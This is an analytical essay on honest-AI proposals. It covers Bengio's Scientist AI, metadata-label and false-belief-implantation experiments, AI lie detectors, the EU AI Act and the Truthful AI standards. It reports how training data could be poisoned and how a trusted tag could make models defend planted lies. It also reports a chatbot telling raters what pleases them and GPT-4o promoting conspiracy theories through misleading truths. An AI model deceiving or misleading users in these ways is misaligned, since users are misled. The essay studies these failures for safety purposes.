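Bengio and colleagues expect hypotheses about the world to become the model's main explanations for what people say. Their first reason is that the state of the world usually causes people's beliefs, which in turn influence what they say. An account that includes the underlying fact should therefore predict their statements better than one that takes each statement as given.

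They also argue that a single fact can explain many records. If a compound has a certain property, that fact can explain a laboratory report, a textbook passage and a customer complaint, even if they are in different languages. Without that fact, each would need a separate explanation. Facts also limit which other facts can be true, whereas two people can contradict each other and the records of what they said can both be accurate.

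In an interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio applied this reasoning to the claim that the Earth is flat. He said the model need not accept the claim, however many people made it. A better explanation would be that they belong to a group that shares a false belief, because that also fits everything else known about the planet.

The flat Earth is an easy case because there is plenty of independent evidence against it. A coordinated lie can be harder to detect because it may explain people's statements as economically as the truth does. "The companies agreed to deny it" and "nicotine is not addictive" each account for thousands of tobacco-industry statements, and only evidence from outside those statements can show which is right. In Krestnikov's experiments, small models failed to reject errors that followed one consistent false rule. Those models only predicted text and had no explicit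 hypotheses, so the results do not refute Bengio's argument, but they show that economy alone may not favour the truth.

A model could also explain what people say by estimating what they believe. "Most people think *X*" often explains their words more directly than *X* itself. If the model took "*X* is true" to mean "most people think *X*", it would repeat any lie that had convinced most people. Bengio and colleagues reply that the same words name both the hypothesis and the claim, and that a wrong meaning would eventually conflict with measurements, paraphrases and logical consequences. They acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

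Experiments therefore still need to test the premises that factual hypotheses will dominate the model's explanations and that statements in factual form will keep their intended meaning. For the second premise, Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing the model's answers to "*X* is true" and "someone said *X*", and checking that its answers stay consistent when researchers paraphrase, translate or negate a statement. These tests would catch a model that contradicted itself, but one that consistently reported popular opinion might pass many of them. To catch that model, the tests would need to include popular falsehoods.

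### An honest answer can still be wrong

Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean calibrated, fair and non-strategic. When a calibrated system gives statements a probability of 70 percent, about 70 percent of them are true. A non-strategic system does not adjust its answers based on the effects they might have.

The training is meant to secure the second property by never rewarding the Predictor for the effects of its answers. For example, developers could not choose between two versions based on which one users preferred. If an answer affected the world, that effect could enter the data only as a new record for a later round of training. This removes the incentive to please raters that ordinary chatbot training can create.

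But a system can be honest in this sense and still be wrong, because the posterior depends on the prior and the available records. If those records overwhelmingly supported a lie, an honest Predictor would report that the lie was probably true.

Bengio and colleagues also want to prevent unjustified confidence. For a chosen tolerance *ρ*, they count a failure when *Q* gives a statement a probability above 1 − *ρ*/2 although the posterior is below 1 − *ρ*, or when it makes the matching error near zero. If *ρ* is 0.1, an answer above 95 percent is a failure when the posterior is below 90 percent. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training.

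The proof is short because it assumes the hardest part, which is that *Q* approaches the posterior on the questions people ask. It also compares the Predictor with the posterior, not the truth, so confidently repeating a lie would not count as a failure if the records justified that confidence. Finally, it concerns how often failures occur across all questions, so a few questions could still produce overconfident answers, and a liar would have reason to look for them.

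These accuracy results hold only in the limit, as data and computation grow. To deal with the errors of a real system, Bengio and colleagues propose using wider safety margins and having the system give no answer where uncertainty is large. They leave measuring the size of those errors to future work.

### Deciding what counts as a fact

The plan depends on sorting records correctly, but Bengio and colleagues give only requirements for contextualisation, not a finished algorithm. Their cautious rule is to treat anything other than a measurement, a computation or a proof as a communication act.

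The examples are less strict than the rule. The paper puts "The Earth orbits the Sun" in factual form, although it is a conclusion from many observations rather than a single measurement. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, reasoning that accurate sources support it. In the 1950s, tobacco companies and their critics disagreed about whether to accept that statement. People sorting the records then would have had to either wait for agreement, which would have given the industry a veto, or decide the question themselves.

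If the sorter labels a true measurement as a mere claim, the model loses some evidence but can still infer the fact from other records. Labeling a falsehood as a fact is much worse, because the posterior then gives it a probability of 1, and no amount of contrary testimony can lower that. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and recommend checking data quality and assigning more uncertainty where errors are likely.

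A liar would therefore gain most by getting a false measurement into factual form. A company could run a biased test, report only the best result or invent the readings. A sorter that checked whether a file came from laboratory equipment would detect none of this. The safest policy would be to give factual form only to measurements that independent laboratories had repeated, but then even fewer records would qualify.

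### Few facts to learn from

Bengio and colleagues anticipate the objection that a model might not learn to use the factual form properly outside mathematics and science, because almost all its other data would be communication acts. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that for history, psychology and society, there is usually only what people have said, and they often contradict each other.

They respond by requiring every claim to appear among its own possible explanations. Training would then have the Predictor estimate the truth of claims in every field, including those with no factual records. They also expect the meaning of the factual form to carry over from fields with good measurements to other fields, as language models already apply familiar words to new subjects.

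The rule solves only part of the problem, because it gives the Predictor practice but no correct answers. The table above shows how opposite estimates can explain the same assertion. Measurements of other phones could help with a claim about a battery, but there may be nothing comparable to learn from when the claim is about a politician's private promise.

It would also do little to catch statements that are true but misleading. The claim about US emissions between 2007 and 2017 is accurate, so the required hypothesis would get a high probability. To expose the choice of 2007, the Explainer would have to generate the hypothesis that the speaker picked the peak year on purpose, which the rule doesn't require.

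### Claims with no agreed answer

Political and moral statements raise a different objection, because putting "torture is wrong" in a dataset of true and false statements might first require deciding whether moral claims can be true at all. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by recording only that a particular person said it, a claim everyone can accept is either true or false. They likewise treat "Red is the best color" as an expression of the speaker's preference.

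This works for storing the statement, but a user may still ask whether torture is wrong. Bengio and colleagues say Scientist AI would not be guaranteed to reach the moral truth, and they limit their accuracy claims to statements with a definite answer. Someone also has to decide which sentences are claims and which are preferences, and political opponents may disagree about that too.

Mike Pence's claim that US abortion law was "more aligned with China and North Korea" has several possible meanings. Bengio and colleagues want the model to express such ambiguity as uncertainty. But a probability of 50 percent could mean that the claim is true on one reading and false on another, or that the model lacks information about the laws. A user would need to see the Explainer's statements to tell which.

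### Data from people who want to mislead

An ordinary lie does not violate the theory's assumptions, because the dataset records only that someone said it. Bengio and colleagues do assume that nobody has constructed the data to produce a particular effect once the system is in use. They think this would be difficult to do and very unlikely to happen by accident, but they do not analyze deliberate attacks of this kind.

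The theory also requires that an unlimited amount of data would reveal everything observation could show about how the world works. Liars who control the evidence can prevent this, as the tobacco companies did before the 1994 leaks.

An audience member at Bengio's 2025 talk said that adversaries who knew how the system prepared its data could manipulate the process and poison the training. Bengio replied that the system would use the factual form only where the truth was known, and that its builders would have to make sure each page came from the website named in its record. He added that the format would stop a model from treating text on a web page as an instruction.

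Those measures would block some attacks, though the last one deals with hidden commands, not false claims. Checking a web address shows where a page came from but not who is behind it. The Pravda network's articles, for example, would enter the data as communication acts by many apparently separate sources. The model could discount them if it inferred a common origin, but the label alone would not reveal one.

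In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues claim only partial protection against poisoning. The model would treat a planted falsehood as evidence that some source had published it, and the claim would have to compete with other explanations. They acknowledge that attackers could still alter much of the training data or corrupt the sorting program.

### Experiments with labelled text

Several teams have trained models on text labelled with its source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address in front of its text, then finished training without the addresses so that the models would also work without them. The models learned faster, and adding a suitable address to a prompt could steer their behaviour. Replacing the addresses with meaningless codes showed that the labels helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

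*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained on 60 billion tokens with web addresses included matched the average score, across nine tasks, of a model trained on 100 billion tokens without them. Labels for topic or educational quality did not noticeably speed up training. This is mildly discouraging for reliability labels, because a reliability rating is more like a quality score than a web address. However, how well a lesson is written doesn't determine whether it is true.

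Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages whose hidden properties the researchers controlled. When the prompt was short, models trained with labels were worse at inferring those properties than models trained without labels. They seem to have learned less about inferring the properties from the text because the labels had supplied the answer during training. Scientist AI might have the same weakness when someone gives it a claim without saying who made it.

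None of these experiments tested whether labels help a model reject lies. Experiments that labelled false statements as false come closer to testing this, and their results are less encouraging. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that training on documents marked as false still made models more likely to believe the claims in them. The markers helped mainly with egregious falsehoods. Orland, in *Study finds LLMs persist in treating false claims as true*, describes a similar result. Even when researchers added explicit warnings to whole documents or individual sentences, models trained on them still tended to present the false claims as true.

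A communication-act label gives a weaker signal than an explicit warning because it identifies only who made the claim. But these models began as ordinary language models and continued to learn by predicting text, so repeating a claim could lower their training penalty regardless of the warning. Scientist AI would have a different training target, and Bengio and colleagues do not intend to start from a pretrained language model. The results therefore suggest that labels are not enough under ordinary training, but leave open whether labels would work with the new target.

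*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) shows that a label can have a strong effect when training gives it a clear meaning. The researchers trained models to accept whatever appeared inside a tag marked "facts". They measured a signal in the models' internal activity that normally indicates a false statement. The signal averaged 0.31 to 0.34, depending on the model, for false statements outside the tag, and 0.00 to 0.01 for those inside it.

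The models' answers changed as well. The researchers put 80 false statements inside the tag and argued against each one in four conversations. After two rebuttals, the original model still held to the false statement in 0.6 percent of conversations, compared with 47 to 55 percent for the trained models.

So a model can learn to treat the same sentence differently depending on its label, as Scientist AI requires. The sorting matters because the models in this experiment had learned to accept the tag without checking its contents, so anyone who could put a lie inside it could make them defend the lie.

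### What LawZero has built so far

The 2026 paper is theoretical, and no results from a trained Scientist AI appear to be public. LawZero announced the paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which described experiments that could test the assumptions but reported no outcomes. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. In September, Canada and Germany promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars, according to LawZero (2026). In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still in development.

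The first version may differ a good deal from the theory. Bengio agreed with Rob Wiblin, his interviewer at 80,000 Hours, that LawZero could soon train a "scrappy" system, but said the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to it because it wouldn't meet all the conditions. Wiblin suggested using existing language models to label who said what and to compile a list of facts, starting with those that 99.9 percent of people would accept, and Bengio said this was exactly the plan.

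That would be a practical start, but it would have the same problem as probes, because facts that nearly everyone accepts cannot be used to separate truth from popular belief. The language models doing the sorting could also pass on falsehoods from their own training text. An early version could still show whether the factual form gives better answers than an ordinary model does, if the test included successful lies that the sorting models had not recognised.

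## What happens when people act on a machine's verdict?

A lie detector, a fact-checker or a system like Scientist AI can only estimate how likely it is that a claim is false or its speaker insincere. Someone then has to decide whether to accuse a person, remove a post or refuse a visa. People don't always follow the machine's verdict, so its accuracy alone doesn't determine how many honest people they accuse or how many lies they believe.

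### How access to a lie detector changes accusations

In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) asked people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans. A writer earned £2 if a later reader believed the false one. The researchers trained the language model BERT on these statements. It labelled 81 percent of the false statements and 47 percent of the true ones as lies.

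Another 2,040 people then judged one statement each, earning £0.50 if they were correct. They knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. One group had no access to the algorithm, one saw its verdict automatically, and one could buy the verdict for £0.05. A fourth group could also ask to buy it, but those who asked learned that it was unavailable. The shares of liars and honest writers in the table are derived from the published accuracy figures.

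| Group | Writers accused | Liars accused | Honest writers accused | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 19% | 16% | 23% | 46% |
| Asked for the verdict in vain, or didn't ask | 23% | 22% | 25% | 48% |
| Saw the verdict automatically | 30% | 37% | 24% | 56% |
| Could buy the verdict | 32% | 33% | 31% | 51% |
| Algorithm alone | 64% | 81% | 47% | 67% |

Without the algorithm, people accused few writers of lying and did no better than guessing. When everyone saw the verdict, they accused more than twice as many liars and hardly any more honest writers. When people had to pay to see it, accusations of honest writers rose too, from 23 to 31 percent. The difference between the automatic and paid groups in accusations of honest writers could be chance, but the two groups clearly used the verdict differently. About a third of those who could buy the verdict did. When the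 verdict was "lie", these buyers accused the writer 85 percent of the time, compared with only 40 percent for people who were shown it automatically.

People who asked for the verdict may have been more suspicious to begin with. In the group that could not get it, those who had asked accused 28 percent of writers, compared with 21 percent among those who had not. A gap that large would arise by chance only about seven times in a hundred, so a modest difference remains possible, although Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people who ask are not inherently more inclined to accuse. The researchers also suggest that an algorithm lets accusers shift responsibility to a machine, but expected guilt did not predict who asked for the verdict. People asked more often if they thought the algorithm was better at detecting lies than the average person, or than themselves.

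The accusers never met the writers and risked only a small bonus. People have more to lose when they wrongly accuse a colleague or a customer, which might make them more cautious. But half of the statements in the experiment were lies. Where lies are rare, buyers who followed this algorithm would mostly accuse honest people.

### Why people resist a confident accusation

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* found that people followed an AI lie detector less closely when it was confident. In this 2025 experiment, 373 people read accounts of operations, car accidents and missed deadlines, half of which contained lies. Each account appeared beside the detector's verdict, on a scale from −50 (a confident "lie") to +50 (a confident "truthful"). Participants gave their own rating on the same scale.

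The detector was fictitious, and the researchers made up its verdicts so that they were right either 54 or 89 percent of the time. They told participants which accuracy rate applied. People's ratings were on average 19 points closer to the truthful end than the AI's when the verdict was "lie", but only 5 points closer to the deceptive end when it was "truthful". They disagreed most with the most confident "lie" verdicts.

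The scale explains part of this pattern. Someone who ignores the AI and leaves the slider at zero is 45 points from a very confident verdict of −45, but only 5 points from a hesitant one of −5. This can't be the whole explanation, because disagreement grew with the AI's confidence for "lie" verdicts but not for "truthful" ones.

Rejecting the verdicts was a mistake only when the detector was good. People who saw the 89 percent version had an AUC of 0.76 (guessing gives 0.5), compared with 0.90 for the AI's own ratings. With the 54 percent version, people scored 0.57 and the AI 0.54, so ignoring it did not hurt their performance. Real detectors fall between the two versions. The paper also describes a 2021 experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere with a real classifier that was 69 percent accurate. When people could adjust or overrule its verdicts, accuracy fell to chance.

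The researchers suggest two reasons for the resistance. People overrate their own ability to spot lies, and participants who thought they could do better than the AI disagreed with it more. People may also want a stronger reason before calling someone a liar, although accusations in this experiment had no consequences for anyone.

Both experiments suggest that people discount accusations they did not ask for, but the first shows that people who pay for one usually act on it. A police force or insurer that buys a lie detector probably resembles the paying group. People in the 2025 experiment most resisted the accusations the detector was most confident about, which complicates protecting honest speakers by having it flag only those cases.

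### When a fact-check makes readers worse at judging news

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested AI fact-checks in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. ChatGPT 3.5, which could not search the web, wrote the fact-checks in early 2023.

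| | ChatGPT said "false" | ChatGPT was unsure | ChatGPT said "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| 20 false headlines | 18 | 2 | 0 |

The researchers measured *discernment*, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. It was 4.5 points lower among people who saw every fact-check than among people who saw none, but that difference could be due to chance. The evidence of harm is clearer for particular headlines. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. The fact-checks also did some good, making people 11 points more willing to share the true headlines that ChatGPT confirmed. All of these results depend on very few headlines.

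Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points, but the comparison favours them for reasons unrelated to who wrote them. Each gave a plain, correct verdict and commented on the publisher's reputation, and the researchers collected responses to them about a year after the others. The result is better evidence that clear, correct fact-checks work than that readers prefer human ones.

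Another group could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers. People who looked were 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false. Looking may not have caused the belief, because people may have looked up headlines they already believed and then ignored the answer.

None of the three experiments used a current AI system. The best models tested on VeriTaS were usually right when they could search the web, so they would probably call fewer true headlines false than ChatGPT 3.5 did. If so, their average effect on readers could be positive, but each remaining error might do more harm because people have more reason to believe a checker that is usually right.

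### Two errors that harm different people

Wrongly labeling an honest speaker a liar mainly harms that person, who may lose a job or an asylum claim, while clearing a lie harms everyone who believes it. The accused person usually knows and can complain, but people who believe a lie rarely know they have been misled. A company that judged its detector by complaints would therefore hear far more about false accusations than about missed lies.

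A simple rule shows how the two harms should affect a decision. Let *p* be the probability that a statement is a lie, *A* the harm of accusing an honest person and *M* the harm of letting a lie pass. An accusation does less expected harm than silence only if

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

If a false accusation is nine times as harmful as a missed lie, the accuser should be more than 90 percent sure. In the weekend-plans experiment, 63 percent of the algorithm's accusations were correct. That rate would justify accusing someone only if a false accusation were less than about 1.7 times as harmful as a missed lie.

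The certainty required before acting on a verdict should depend on the use. An asylum office should demand far more certainty than a website deciding whether to send a post about a fake cure to a human reviewer. In fact-checking, a single wrong verdict can also harm both publishers and readers. When ChatGPT called true headlines false, it harmed the publishers and the readers who stopped believing the headlines.

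### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act does not ban lie detection as such, but it classes AI systems as high-risk if police, border or immigration authorities use them as "polygraphs or similar tools". Analysing words is enough to bring a system into this category. The European Commission's guidance *Migration, asylum and border control management*, from the AI Act Service Desk, gives the example of a system that scores a traveller's credibility from verbal and non-verbal answers. A program that only transcribes or translates an interview falls outside the category.

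The same guidance treats a system that judges the plausibility of an asylum seeker's story as high-risk. A program that only highlights differences between two statements is exempt, unless it presents them as a credibility problem. For police work, the AI Act Service Desk lists tools that analyse suspects' facial micro-expressions or pupils, and tools that assess witnesses by whether their statements are consistent, whether they fit verified facts and how accurate the witnesses have been in the past. So the law covers checks on evidence and track records as well as lie detection in the narrow sense.

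Police and border authorities may still use high-risk systems, subject to requirements on accuracy, documentation and human oversight. But the Act does not itself make a police lie detector lawful. Statewatch's *Annex I* lists the high-risk police uses and includes the condition that other EU or national law must permit them.

The Act has separate rules for emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. It bans this in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons, and treats it as high-risk elsewhere. An employer who used a voice analyser to judge whether staff were nervous or hiding something would probably break the ban. Running a text classifier on their emails would not break this particular rule, because the words of an email are not biometric data.

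The dates below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Most of the Act's other rules | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for polygraph-like tools and other high-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |

The last group of rules was due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them, partly because the technical standards companies need were not ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

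The polygraph category covers only public authorities and those acting for them, so it would not apply to an insurer that used the same software to check damage claims. Some other countries restrict private use more directly. In the United States, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors on staff and job applicants, though Congress wrote it with physical devices in mind.

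The experiments also suggest that human oversight may not be a reliable safeguard. People who bought the weekend-plans verdict rarely overruled an accusation, and people who saw the fictitious 89 percent detector made its results worse. An official who reviews a machine's verdict needs independent evidence about the case, because reviewing the same statement again adds little.

### A standard for what machines assert

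The AI Act regulates lie detectors because of what officials may do with the results. Evans and colleagues propose broader standards for AI systems' own statements. Those standards would cover a chatbot's verdict that a politician's claim is false, since the verdict is itself a statement that may be wrong.

The main proposal in *Truthful AI* is to prohibit *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Feasibility depends on what information the system had, what AI systems of the time could do and how much care the subject demands. The system's reason for making the statement doesn't matter, so nobody has to establish what it believes or intends. This also closes a loophole in which a developer trains a system to believe a useful falsehood and then calls it honest.

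A chatbot that gives the wrong voter registration deadline when the right one is on an official website would clearly be negligent. It is less clear whether ChatGPT's verdicts on the four true headlines were negligent, because it could not look up recent news, but it could have answered that it didn't know, as it did for 13 others. A lie detector that reported "this person is lying" based on a weak statistical signal would also be negligent, even when it happened to be right, because negligence depends on how likely a statement is to be false given the evidence.

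Evans and colleagues give several reasons for holding AI systems to a higher standard than people. One system could tell different lies to millions of users, each tailored to the listener. Laws against human lying often require proof of intent or harm, and an AI system has no reputation or freedom to lose. Testing a system before release, or recording and checking its statements, should be cheaper than monitoring people. A restriction on machines also need not limit anyone's freedom of speech.

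According to the paper, competition doesn't make such rules unnecessary, even though customers prefer truthful products, because customers can't detect every falsehood and much of the benefit of truthful AI goes to people who did not pay for it. The paper compares the problem to corruption, which persists in many countries even though customers would prefer honest companies.

The standard would miss falsehoods that no system of the time could recognise, and it would not prohibit true but misleading statements like those GPT-4o used to promote conspiracy theories. To detect such statements, Evans and colleagues suggest that users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a knowledgeable third party would consider the conversation misleading. A truthful system that had misled the user would have to admit it or refuse to answer, and a refusal would itself be suspicious. But this helps only users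 who already have doubts, which a skilful deceiver tries not to raise.

### Who would judge the truth

*Truthful AI* describes two groups that could apply a standard. Certifiers would test systems before release, and adjudicators would rule on disputed statements afterwards. The paper also warns that political interests could capture these bodies and use them for propaganda or censorship. For example, a government might appoint sympathetic judges. Their rulings could outlast the government if later judges followed them as precedent or relied on AI systems that the earlier judges had approved. Controls on machines could also spread to people if society came to expect everyone to have an AI assistant vouch for what they said.

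Honest officials could do similar damage by treating the current consensus as settled. Facebook, for example, removed posts that said COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory, then allowed them again in May 2021. An adjudicator with power over every chatbot could have stopped them all from discussing the idea until then.

Evans and colleagues would let AI systems express almost any view with suitable caveats. A system could say that the Earth seems flat to it if it added that nearly all scientists disagree. They also want adjudicators to hear evidence from the developer, publish detailed reasons in at least some cases, and treat many rulings as provisional. Published reasons let outsiders check whether a ruling rests on evidence or politics, and provisional rulings make mistakes easier to correct.

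Appeals work better for fact-checks than for lie detection. If a fact-checker rates a claim false, the person who made it can point to a document the checker missed, but someone a classifier labels as lying may have no evidence to offer. A person who spent the weekend alone at home can't prove it, and a verdict from a model like BERT comes with no reasons to dispute. The best protection in such cases is to require other evidence before anyone acts on the verdict.

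Several competing checkers would make it harder for one government or company to control what counts as true. But Evans and colleagues point out that having more checkers also gives groups more chances to capture one. Users might also choose whichever checker favours their side. The paper suggests an alternative, which is to use decentralised bodies modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets. Community Notes already works somewhat like this by requiring approval from people who usually disagree, though that also lets either side block a correction.

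A checker can also decline to give a verdict. Evans and colleagues argue that this makes a high standard achievable, because a system needs only to recognize when it doesn't know the answer. But an "unsure" response can still influence readers, and in the headline experiment it raised belief in two false headlines. ChatGPT was unsure about 13 of the 20 true headlines but only 2 of the 20 false ones, so its uncertainty was fairly strong evidence that a headline was true.

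Regular users of a checker that nearly always catches falsehoods might learn to treat "unsure" as approval. A liar would then benefit whenever the checker could not settle a claim. A developer could test for this by measuring how often the checker abstains on true claims and on false ones. An abstention gives no evidence either way only if the two rates are the same.
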